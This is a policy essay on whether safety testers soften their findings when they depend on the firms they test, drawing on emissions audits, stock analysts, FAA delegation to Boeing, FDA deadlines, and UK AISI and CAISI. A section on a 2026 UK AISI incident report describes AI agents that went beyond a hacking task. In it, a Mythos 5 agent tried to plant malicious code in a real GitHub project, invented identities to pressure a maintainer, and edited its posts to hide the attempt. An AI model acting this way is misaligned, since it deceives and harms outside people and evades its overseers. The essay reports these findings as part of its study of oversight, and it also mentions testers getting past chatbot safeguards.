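New York State requires car owners to have their vehicles' emissions tested, which they can do at any of thousands of private garages. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere in the years studied, so garages couldn't compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing their cars. Later repairs and servicing bring in far more than the test, an estimated $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

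In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They found that each extra rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood and year.

That is a small number, but only 7% of cars failed. One more rival led inspectors to pass roughly one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival probably had about three times the average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition caused at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

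Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, they had no second measurement of each car, so they had to infer leniency from the pattern of results. The pattern is fairly convincing:

- Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. They have no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient.
- Owners of luxury cars switch garages less often. Competition had almost no effect on whether their cars passed.
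- Mechanics can erase a car's record of faults before a test. This also resets some of the car's self-checks, which take a while to complete again. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two self-checks incomplete, but newer cars were allowed only one, which made the trick harder. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had little effect on the newer ones.

However, garages choose where to open, so rivals do not appear at random, and Bennett and colleagues say they cannot definitively show cause and effect.

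In Gujarat, plants could shop for both a low price and a lenient auditor, so the trial leaves open whether choice of auditor leads to leniency without price competition. In New York the price was fixed, and leniency still grew with the number of garages an owner could choose from. A standard fee therefore offers little protection if the customer can still pick the tester.

The Gujarat and New York figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that dependence matters less in New York. The Gujarat trial replaced the whole auditing arrangement, while the New York figure measures only the effect of adding one more competitor when nearly all garages already depend on their customers. Earlier studies of the older tailpipe test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

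In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on its garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Some leniency remained despite this enforcement, perhaps because checking a garage is not the same as retesting the car.

New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones. They had few regular customers, and about three quarters of them closed within two years. If an AI law let developers choose from a list of approved evaluators, a longer list would increase the supply of testers but also give developers more chances to find a lenient one. New testing companies looking for their first big client might be the most lenient.

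### Analysts whom managers can freeze out

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings and advise investors whether to buy or sell. They get much of their information from the managers of the companies they judge. Managers have no legal duty to talk to them, so analysts are in much the same position as AI testers with voluntary access deals.

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for signs that managers punish criticism. They could not listen to private conversations, so they measured the accuracy of analysts' earnings forecasts. If managers tell an analyst more after a favourable recommendation, the analyst's next forecasts should become more accurate relative to other analysts'. The study covered roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable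 recommendations* (2006). Analysts who upgraded a stock gained more accuracy than those who downgraded one.

Matsumoto listed ways companies can shut out a critical analyst, such as not returning calls, cancelling meetings and refusing to take the analyst's questions. An analyst who expects this treatment may decide not to publish a negative report. Unpublished reports never enter the data, so the study can detect punishment but not the full amount of self-censorship.

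In October 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced Regulation Fair Disclosure, which bans companies from giving important information to selected analysts before releasing it to the public. Chen and Matsumoto found that favourable analysts had an advantage before the rule but found no such advantage afterwards. That suggests the rule worked, but they had about seven years of data from before it and only 20 months from after it, so they could have missed a weaker form of favouritism in the shorter period.

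The management magazine strategy+business reported similar evidence from a study of analysts who had school ties to a company's executives. Investors who followed these analysts' "buy" recommendations would have earned 8.16% before the rule and nothing afterwards. In Britain, where the rule does not apply, school ties still predicted which recommendations were accurate. This makes it less likely that such ties had lost their value everywhere.

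But managers had other ways to reward a friendly analyst. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, studied transcripts of calls held after the rule, in which managers discuss results in public and choose which analysts may ask questions. Everybody hears the answer, but it is most useful to the analyst who asked, because it fills a gap in that analyst's research. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to be allowed to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a stock lost access to the call, but only if they were not prestigious.

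*Playing Favorites* (2025) confirms that companies call on friendly analysts more often, and finds the same in other countries. In Sealed Air's April 2007 call, for example, only a few of the eleven analysts who covered the company took part, and they joked with the chief executive and asked nothing difficult. Companies that call mostly on friendly analysts tend to have worse earnings surprises later, and more often have to correct their accounts.

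Markov and Subasi (2014), in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, found that brokers who host investor conferences for a company publish more accurate forecasts about it than other brokers. Access can make a tester both better informed and more reluctant to offend, so accuracy does not prove independence.

Researchers disagree about whether forecasts became less biased. Mohanram and Sunder found that quarterly forecasts became more optimistic after the rule, according to Hovakimian and Saenyasiri's *Conflicts of Interest and Analysts Behavior* (2010). Mohanram and Sunder attributed this to the 2001 recession, when an unexpected fall in earnings made ordinary forecasts look too optimistic. Herrmann, Hope and Thomas found some decline in bias. Sunder viewed the rule positively overall, recalling in Caley's *Savvy Financial Analysts Have Adapted to Regulation Fair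 Disclosure* that "quid pro quo was part of the old system" and saying that analysts' views had since become more diverse.

The evidence that the rule reduced private favours is better than the evidence that it made analysts more candid. The first effect does not guarantee the second, because an analyst who no longer gains from flattering a company may still do it out of habit, or to please an employer that wants the company's business.

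Even the reduction in favours depended on enforcement. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, 2025) reports that selective disclosure increased after the SEC lost a case against the software company Siebel Systems, although the rule had not changed, and faded once the agency resumed enforcement in 2009. Lawyers surveyed thought the Siebel outcome had made managers less worried about liability.

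Managers can comply with Regulation FD by telling nobody anything, and some did disclose less, so it is not a model of compulsory access. Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013), in *Regulation FD*, reviewed the research and concluded that the average company's investors were no worse informed, but that less information reached the market about small and high-technology companies. A similar rule for AI might require a developer that gives one qualified tester early access to a model to offer all the others the same terms. The developer would then find it harder to punish one critic, but more tempting to give no one access unless the law set a minimum.

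### Fewer firms and no agreed measure of the truth

All three cases support the assumption that people who examine companies respond to what those companies can do to them. This probably holds for AI testers too, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to pollution or share prices, but the remedies are harder to apply to AI testing.

Random assignment worked in Gujarat with hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. AI has far fewer developers and testers, so a team that offends a developer this year might well be assigned to the same developer next year. Assignment would at least stop the developer from firing the team, but a team that also relies on developers for other work or for computing credits would still have a reason to be lenient.

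Frequent reassignment would also waste expertise, because a tester needs time to learn how a developer's models and safeguards work. Duflo and colleagues recognise this problem in financial auditing, where an auditor has to learn a client's books, and suggest assignments of more than a year in such markets. Longer assignments seem sensible for AI too, although they give testers and developers more time to become friends.

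Having few testers might offer some protection. A developer can't shop around much if there are only two credible evaluators and each has a valuable reputation to lose. Mayew's results also suggest that companies are slower to punish a prestigious critic. But Duflo and colleagues note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without oversight. The New York study is another reason for caution. The first rival made the most difference there, so going from one tester to two could matter more than going from six to seven.

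The biggest obstacle is checking the testers' work. An engineer in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same equipment, and a large gap between the two readings meant that the auditor had probably cheated. Two AI testers may honestly disagree about whether a model can plan a cyberattack, because one may have written better instructions, given the model better tools or spent another week on the problem. A bonus for agreeing with a second tester could encourage both to run the same easy test.

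In New York, garages cheated most on older cars, where the rules made cheating easiest. Leniency is harder to spot in AI testing, because an AI tester has far more discretion than a mechanic and never has to falsify a score. For example, it can stop after the third attempt when a tenth would have succeeded.

A second team could still rerun a sample of tests from complete records, which would expose invented or omitted results, though not a lack of effort. A regulator could also use an idea from economic theory that Duflo and colleagues mention, in which an overseer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the regulator might train a hidden dangerous ability into a model, mix that model in with the real ones, and see which testers report it. A tester that failed to report it might be incompetent or timid, and either would be good reason to worry. But the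 method works only if testers can't tell the planted model from a real one, which would be difficult if they know every major developer's models well.

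## Compulsory testing of aircraft and medicines

In the United States, a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, and a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Neither agency depends on a company's goodwill for access, because a company that refuses to cooperate cannot sell its new product.

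But neither agency had enough experts to examine every product quickly, so both came to rely on the industries they oversee. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. The FDA collects fees from drug companies and in return promises to decide by a deadline.

### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a design meets each safety requirement, and the FAA has to find that it does. The law lets the agency delegate much of this work. As acting head of the FAA, Elwell defended the practice in *Statement of Daniel K. Elwell*, saying that it dated back to the 1920s and that Congress had continually expanded it. Delegation makes sense because the engineers who designed a part usually know more about it than any official.

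Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them manufacturers' employees, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation, cites an engineer who worked under this system. The engineer said that designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. In 2005, on instructions from Congress, the FAA created a new system, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Congress gave Boeing its power* (2019). It works as follows:

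1. The FAA authorises a company, instead of each engineer, to act on its behalf.
2. The company appoints employees to a special unit. Boeing's had about 1,500 members.
3. The FAA decides which certification tasks to give the unit. It should keep those that involve new or safety-critical designs.
4. Members of the unit check designs and test results against the FAA's rules and decide whether they comply.
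5. The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the certificate.

Boeing still paid and supervised these employees. Its managers also acted as intermediaries between them and the FAA's specialists, which spared the agency many routine questions but made it harder for a worried engineer to reach anyone there.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions, and the pilots could not overcome it. Boeing had let MCAS act on data from a single sensor and had not told pilots that it existed.

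In 2013 the FAA gave Boeing 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA kept important facts from the agency. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, although no rule required them to.

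According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff were concerned that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had only decided to keep the name MCAS, but the committee replied that, according to the minutes, the name was for internal use only.

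In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of responding employees authorised to check its aircraft said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% said they worried about what would happen if they reported it. This is direct evidence that some of the people checking the aircraft felt their employer's influence, though the survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision.

Some of the FAA's failures came from poor organisation and had little to do with capture. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Hours later it asked an FAA office to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the office agreed without knowing about the change. FAA test pilots knew about it but didn't tell their colleagues.

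The 787, an earlier Boeing aircraft, provides stronger evidence of capture because the FAA had been warned of the danger. A former FAA engineer testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which decided the container was unnecessary. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke. The FAA grounded the 787 and later required a steel container.

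The FAA surveyed its aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020. In the division that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee said companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and the unhappiest may have been the most likely to do so. However, 69% of respondents felt comfortable reporting safety problems.

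The committee concluded that Boeing had captured the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the report, and they investigated Boeing's delegation programme but no other manufacturer's. But much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own records, so partisanship is a weak explanation for the main findings.

### Changing the rules before and after the crashes

The industry also influenced how much work the FAA delegated. After Congress ordered a review of certification in 2012, the FAA set up a committee co-chaired by one of its own managers and a Boeing employee. The agency used the committee's recommendations to develop plans that included expanding delegation. In 2017 three unions representing FAA staff warned that a reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification by 60%, and that a company with a large financial incentive would not always judge its own designs correctly.

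The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 went further by making it harder for FAA officials to review manufacturers' work, according to an October 2019 New York Times article preserved by News Sniffer. Officials had previously been able to choose whether to delegate a task or keep it. International Business Times reported that Boeing had lobbied for the change, arguing that the FAA's slowness made it harder for Boeing to compete with Airbus. Boeing also helped write a report that congressional aides consulted while drafting the law.

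This is a clear attempt to capture the rules, but it did not cause the crashes, because the FAA had certified the 737 MAX in 2017 under the old rules. The Act loosened some oversight, but the text published by GovInfo also requires the FAA to inspect delegated work regularly and companies to cooperate. The FAA also opened an office to oversee delegation in March 2019, as the Act required.

Congress changed direction after the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which restored the FAA's power to approve individual members of a manufacturer's unit and made it illegal for company managers to interfere with their work. The Act also gave manufacturers until 27 December 2022 to install modern cockpit alerts, as The American Prospect's *Boeing's Lobbying Blitz* explains. The FAA had earlier excused the 737 MAX from such a system, partly because of the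 cost. As the deadline approached, two new versions of the aircraft still lacked certificates. Boeing lobbied for relief, and Congress lifted the requirement for both versions in return for smaller improvements to the alerts.

The FAA also took back some of the work it had delegated. From 2019 its own inspectors, instead of Boeing's staff, issued the certificate that each finished 737 MAX needs before delivery. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the agency limited Boeing's production. In September 2025 the agency began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates again, in alternate weeks.

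A disaster led to stricter testing requirements, but the company kept trying to loosen them. The main protections in the 2020 law have survived its lobbying.

### Industry fees and the FDA's deadlines

The FDA's power to block drugs also grew out of disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, recounts that this law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required trials to test whether drugs worked.

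The FDA mostly judges trials that companies run, so it needs time and staff to read their evidence. By the 1980s patients and companies were complaining about how long reviews took. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees and the agency promised faster decisions in return. It had six months to review a "priority" drug, one offering a significant advance over existing treatments, and twelve months to review a standard one. Congress cut the standard deadline to ten months in 1997.

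The FDA had to meet these deadlines for nine in ten drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports critics' view that the fees made the FDA dependent on the companies it regulated. But the fees give the agency a stronger reason to be quick than to be lenient towards any one company. A drug company cannot take its application to a more lenient agency, whereas the factories in Gujarat and the car owners in New York could choose who checked them, and a timely refusal meets the deadline as well as an approval does. The main danger is that the industry could weaken the rules, because Congress has to renew the programme every five years and companies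 can use each renewal to press for faster reviews.

### Safety problems in drugs approved just before a deadline

In 2008 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a study of the deadlines by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, the medical student Evan James Zucker and the doctor Jerry Avorn. The study compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. About 14% of the near-deadline drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box", the FDA's strongest warning on a label, compared with 3% of the others.

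The FDA disputed the study. Janet Woodcock, a senior official, said the deadlines were only guidelines. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency could not reproduce the figures. Another official, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, drugs approved near a deadline would hardly be unusual.

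Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own data had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs versus 11, so a few classification errors could change the gap considerably. The 88 drugs are also only 28% of the total, which doesn't fit Throckmorton's description. The two sides probably counted deadlines differently.

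*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up, supports the original finding. It begins by showing that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chances had fallen to about a twelfth of that peak. There was no such peak before 1992.

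They then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with the rest. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggest that reviewers may have had too little time at the end to settle warnings and risk-management plans, which could explain the difference.

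Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, so something other than the deadlines might explain the difference. Difficult drugs take longer to review and could pile up near the deadline. But the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which were probably difficult too, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the full explanation. Even if the deadlines caused extra safety problems, they may have helped patients overall by getting good drugs to them sooner.

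### Reputation as a protection against capture

The FDA depends on industry money but remains strict. Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), emphasises its concern for its reputation among doctors, politicians, companies and the public. That concern gives it a reason to be cautious, because the agency is visibly at fault when it approves a drug that harms people, while the people who suffer when it delays a useful drug are much harder to identify. Its most famous success was the reviewer Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide.

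In the earlier model of a tester deciding whether to soften a report, reputation raises the value of reporting honestly. This protection is useful because it doesn't require officials to be unusually brave, and it works without a rival tester or a customer who wants the truth.

Carpenter and colleagues also explain why this protection can fail. If the FDA misses a deadline, it faces a certain, measurable and quick loss of money, whereas the damage to its reputation from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

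The FAA also had an excellent reputation. U.S. airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that this record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. A good reputation can therefore make an agency careful or careless, and it is hard to predict which without knowing who is watching and how soon they would notice a mistake. Doctors see many patients on a new drug within months, whereas a flaw in an aircraft may stay hidden until the aircraft crashes.

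### Which of these problems compulsion caused

Because certification was compulsory, Boeing could not punish the FAA by withholding an aircraft. Instead, pressure reached the agency's engineers through Congress and their own managers.

Compulsory testing also gave Boeing a reason to hide information. Its staff played down MCAS because a new function might have meant more certification work and pilot training, both of which cost money. The theory of stakes predicts this behavior for a release gate. Boeing would have had less reason to disguise the software from a tester with no power over the aircraft, but such a tester could not have made Boeing fix it.

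The conflict of interest inside Boeing's unit came from delegation. The FAA had the same power to block an aircraft before 2005, when it still appointed the engineers itself. The extent of delegation also varied between companies under the same law. An international panel that reviewed the 737 MAX found that the FAA had let Boeing's unit accept some of the plans for certifying the aircraft, which did not appear to be common practice with other manufacturers. A legislature could therefore keep approval compulsory and delegate less of the work, if it were willing to pay for more government engineers.

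A voluntary scheme would also face the shortage of experts and time pressure. A voluntary AI tester works to a launch date that the developer chooses, and the American scheme allows at most 30 days, compared with six or ten months to review a drug. The FDA's experience is a reason not to tie a tester's budget to its speed, but it is hardly an argument for voluntary testing.

These histories are evidence of how a compulsory tester can lose its independence, but they cannot show how often that happens, because failures are better documented than successes. Two crashes led to an 18-month congressional investigation, but Congress does not hold hearings when an FAA engineer makes a manufacturer redesign a part. The United States also has no voluntary aircraft certification system to compare with the compulsory one. The poisonous medicine of 1937 shows what could happen when medicines did not have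 to be tested before sale, but no outside laboratory tested it until people had died, so it is an example of no outside testing rather than of voluntary testing.

### Borrowing the model for AI

Several writers on AI governance want a similar approval process for the most powerful models. *Safe Before Sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, bases its proposal on the FDA and would require developers to prove their systems are safe. *Certified Safe* draws on the FDA's history but bases its procedure mainly on the FAA's. It would require developers to get permission before training any model above a certain size. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show the model met each one. Afterwards, the regulator would check the results and set the conditions for release.

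This would let the regulator intervene before a dangerous model existed, which a test just before launch cannot do. But the developer would design the experiments, and the 737 MAX shows how much a company can gain by deciding how to describe its own product. The risk may be greater in AI because the rules are less settled, so regulators have to learn more from the companies about what to require. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of accidents, while *Certified Safe* lists writing the requirements and finding reliable experiments among its main unsolved problems.

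*Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process remarkably successful because American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 onwards. That count leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in aircraft the FAA had certified. Flying is still extremely safe, but the safety of American flights only partly measures the agency's independence.

The proposal also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers in AI companies, and the Boeing case supports this. The House committee learned from a whistleblower about Boeing's survey on undue pressure, more than two years after the FAA had certified the aircraft.

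## How the British and American government testers have fared under voluntary deals

UK AISI and CAISI see unreleased models only because developers choose to show them, so their records are the most direct evidence of how AI testers behave when they depend on developers' goodwill. UK AISI still publishes its results and CAISI has stopped, although both have had deals with most of the same companies. This difference suggests that pressure from developers isn't the only thing that determines how candid a tester is.

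### How UK AISI came to see unreleased models

UK AISI had trouble getting access at first. When it launched in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to work with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. By the following spring, the press was reporting that companies had not given it the early access it expected. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) fits those reports, because the first technical results it announced came from tests in April 2024 of models that were already public. A new team might have started with public models anyway, so this doesn't prove that any company had refused access.

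Access then improved. UK AISI reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, which says that hiring staff from leading labs helped build the companies' trust. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2025), said in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025.

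The minister, Narayan, told MPs on 8 July 2026 that UK AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that no other country outside the United States had such access before release (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, questioned how deep the tests went. He said UK AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail.

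Both could be right, because a tester can examine every model and still have too little time with some of them. The minister's list also covered only three companies. In January a questioner had asked whether UK AISI also received early access to models from xAI and Meta, and Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities. A developer that refuses access therefore risks little bad publicity, because the government won't name it.

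### A quick report on Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. The company withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test it, and released its findings six days after the announcement, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star.

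The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the harder kind, a model has to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. The attack would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

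UK AISI also reported the limits of these results. The simulated network had no defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. Mythos failed a second simulation involving an industrial system, but it got stuck on ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment. The testers also capped the computing used in each attempt and expected a higher cap to improve scores.

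UK AISI's report on Mythos does well against the standards for a complete report. But publishing it took little courage, because Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos was dangerously good at hacking. A finding that a model is very capable can even make its developer look good. The claim that testers soften their findings is about findings a developer would rather keep quiet.

Some of UK AISI's work on safeguards comes closer to that. The Star reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. This finding applies to all the leading developers, so it puts none of them at a disadvantage. The newspaper also reports that staff got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In another test, staff got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, but the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons.

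### Nineteen actions against real targets

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in a UK AISI hacking test began acting against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI disclosed this on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that testers ran 122 times on a simulated network with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

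In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. UK AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

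By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The difference is large, but one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and agents could build on each other's work. The runs are therefore not independent, and they are weak evidence of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere.

UK AISI accepted part of the blame. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the full extent of the models' abilities. Some of its instructions misled agents into thinking they could not solve the challenge by the intended route. Nobody was watching the runs live, and UK AISI noticed the problem only when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It then ended all the runs within an hour.

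### Do these reports disprove the softening claim?

The July report is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that a tester needing access never publishes anything damaging. UK AISI named the models instead of referring only to "a frontier model", counted the actions of each and described the deception in detail, even though it needed both companies' permission to test their next models.

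There are also reasons not to make too much of it. GitHub and at least one maintainer had seen the malicious code, so the story might have come out anyway. UK AISI was explaining its own security failure, which it could hardly have kept from ministers. Both companies had also recently disclosed similar incidents. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, notes that OpenAI confirmed a break-in by its models in July and that Anthropic then confirmed three. After those disclosures, another incident in August did less damage to Anthropic's reputation than it would have done in June.

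There is no sign that Anthropic punished UK AISI for its harsh report in August. The 17-day lapse in access in September reportedly followed a request from the White House. In the earlier model of a tester deciding whether to soften a report, the tester's fear of losing access matters more than any actual threat. If UK AISI learned from this that a harsh report does not end a relationship, it should be less afraid to write another. This would match the research on stock analysts, in which companies were slower to shut out prestigious analysts.

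The greatest difficulty is that outsiders haven't seen some of the findings. UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star. In an answer in January, Narayan said the institute aims to publish results "where possible".

Suppose a candid tester publishes 90% of its damaging findings and a timid one publishes 20%. If each has made one damaging finding, the candid tester is four and a half times as likely to publish it, so publication is good evidence of candour. But if each has made ten, the timid tester still has an 89% chance of publishing at least one, so a single adverse report hardly helps outsiders tell the two apart.

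UK AISI is probably in the second situation. It has tested dozens of models and found major gaps in every leading one, so it must have made many findings unwelcome to developers. Its published reports show that it discloses some of these, but not whether it discloses most of them or only a few.

Some of the unpublished findings probably led developers to fix their models. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government says that UK AISI's work leads to "tangible changes" in models before release. A private warning that gets a flaw fixed may be better for safety than a public one that teaches people how to exploit it. However, without revealing dangerous instructions or trade secrets, UK AISI could publish how many models it has tested, how many serious findings it has made and how many of them it has withheld. Those figures would be better evidence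 of how independent it is than another adverse report.

### CAISI's wide access and missing reports

The American tester signed its first memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. These gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to unreleased models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) notes that these deals, together with OpenAI's and Anthropic's renegotiated agreements, covered every major American developer. By then the tester, CAISI, had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

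Developers sometimes gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. They could easily have refused, since CAISI has no permanent legal standing and no power to compel them.

On paper, CAISI's access was at least as broad as UK AISI's. But in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and it had not resumed by early November, according to ABC News. No public explanation has emerged. A developer might have objected, the White House might have ordered the halt, or CAISI might have lacked the staff to write publishable reports.

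CAISI was short of money and leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, which says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Burns had given up shares in Anthropic and moved across the country for the job. White House officials objected to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration, and forced Burns out after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months. Since then, the head of CAISI's parent institute has also been CAISI's acting director.

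By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That is weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted CAISI silenced. But OpenAI might prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a compulsory one, as the economic models of voluntary agreements predict.

### A framework that only participants can read

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework for voluntary reviews, after the administration had considered making them mandatory. On 4 August officials went through the draft at the White House with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, as Forlini reported. Officials had no plans to publish the framework, and only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The framework was expected to include rules on confidentiality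 and nondisclosure, which could determine whether a tester may ever publish its findings.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, gives the fullest account of the contents, based on press reports and unnamed sources:

- The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a risk to national security, but it clearly defines neither term.
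- Developers who take part should submit a model in nearly finished form.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single agency runs it.
- During the review the model stays in a secure environment, where even the developer's own employees have limited access.
- Open-weight models appear to fall outside it.

Parts of the framework would suit the largest developers. Smaller companies worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have the government's approval. Semafor reported that some in the industry also worried that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. But limits on a developer's use of its own model would be a real burden, so the framework does not seem to give the big companies everything they want.

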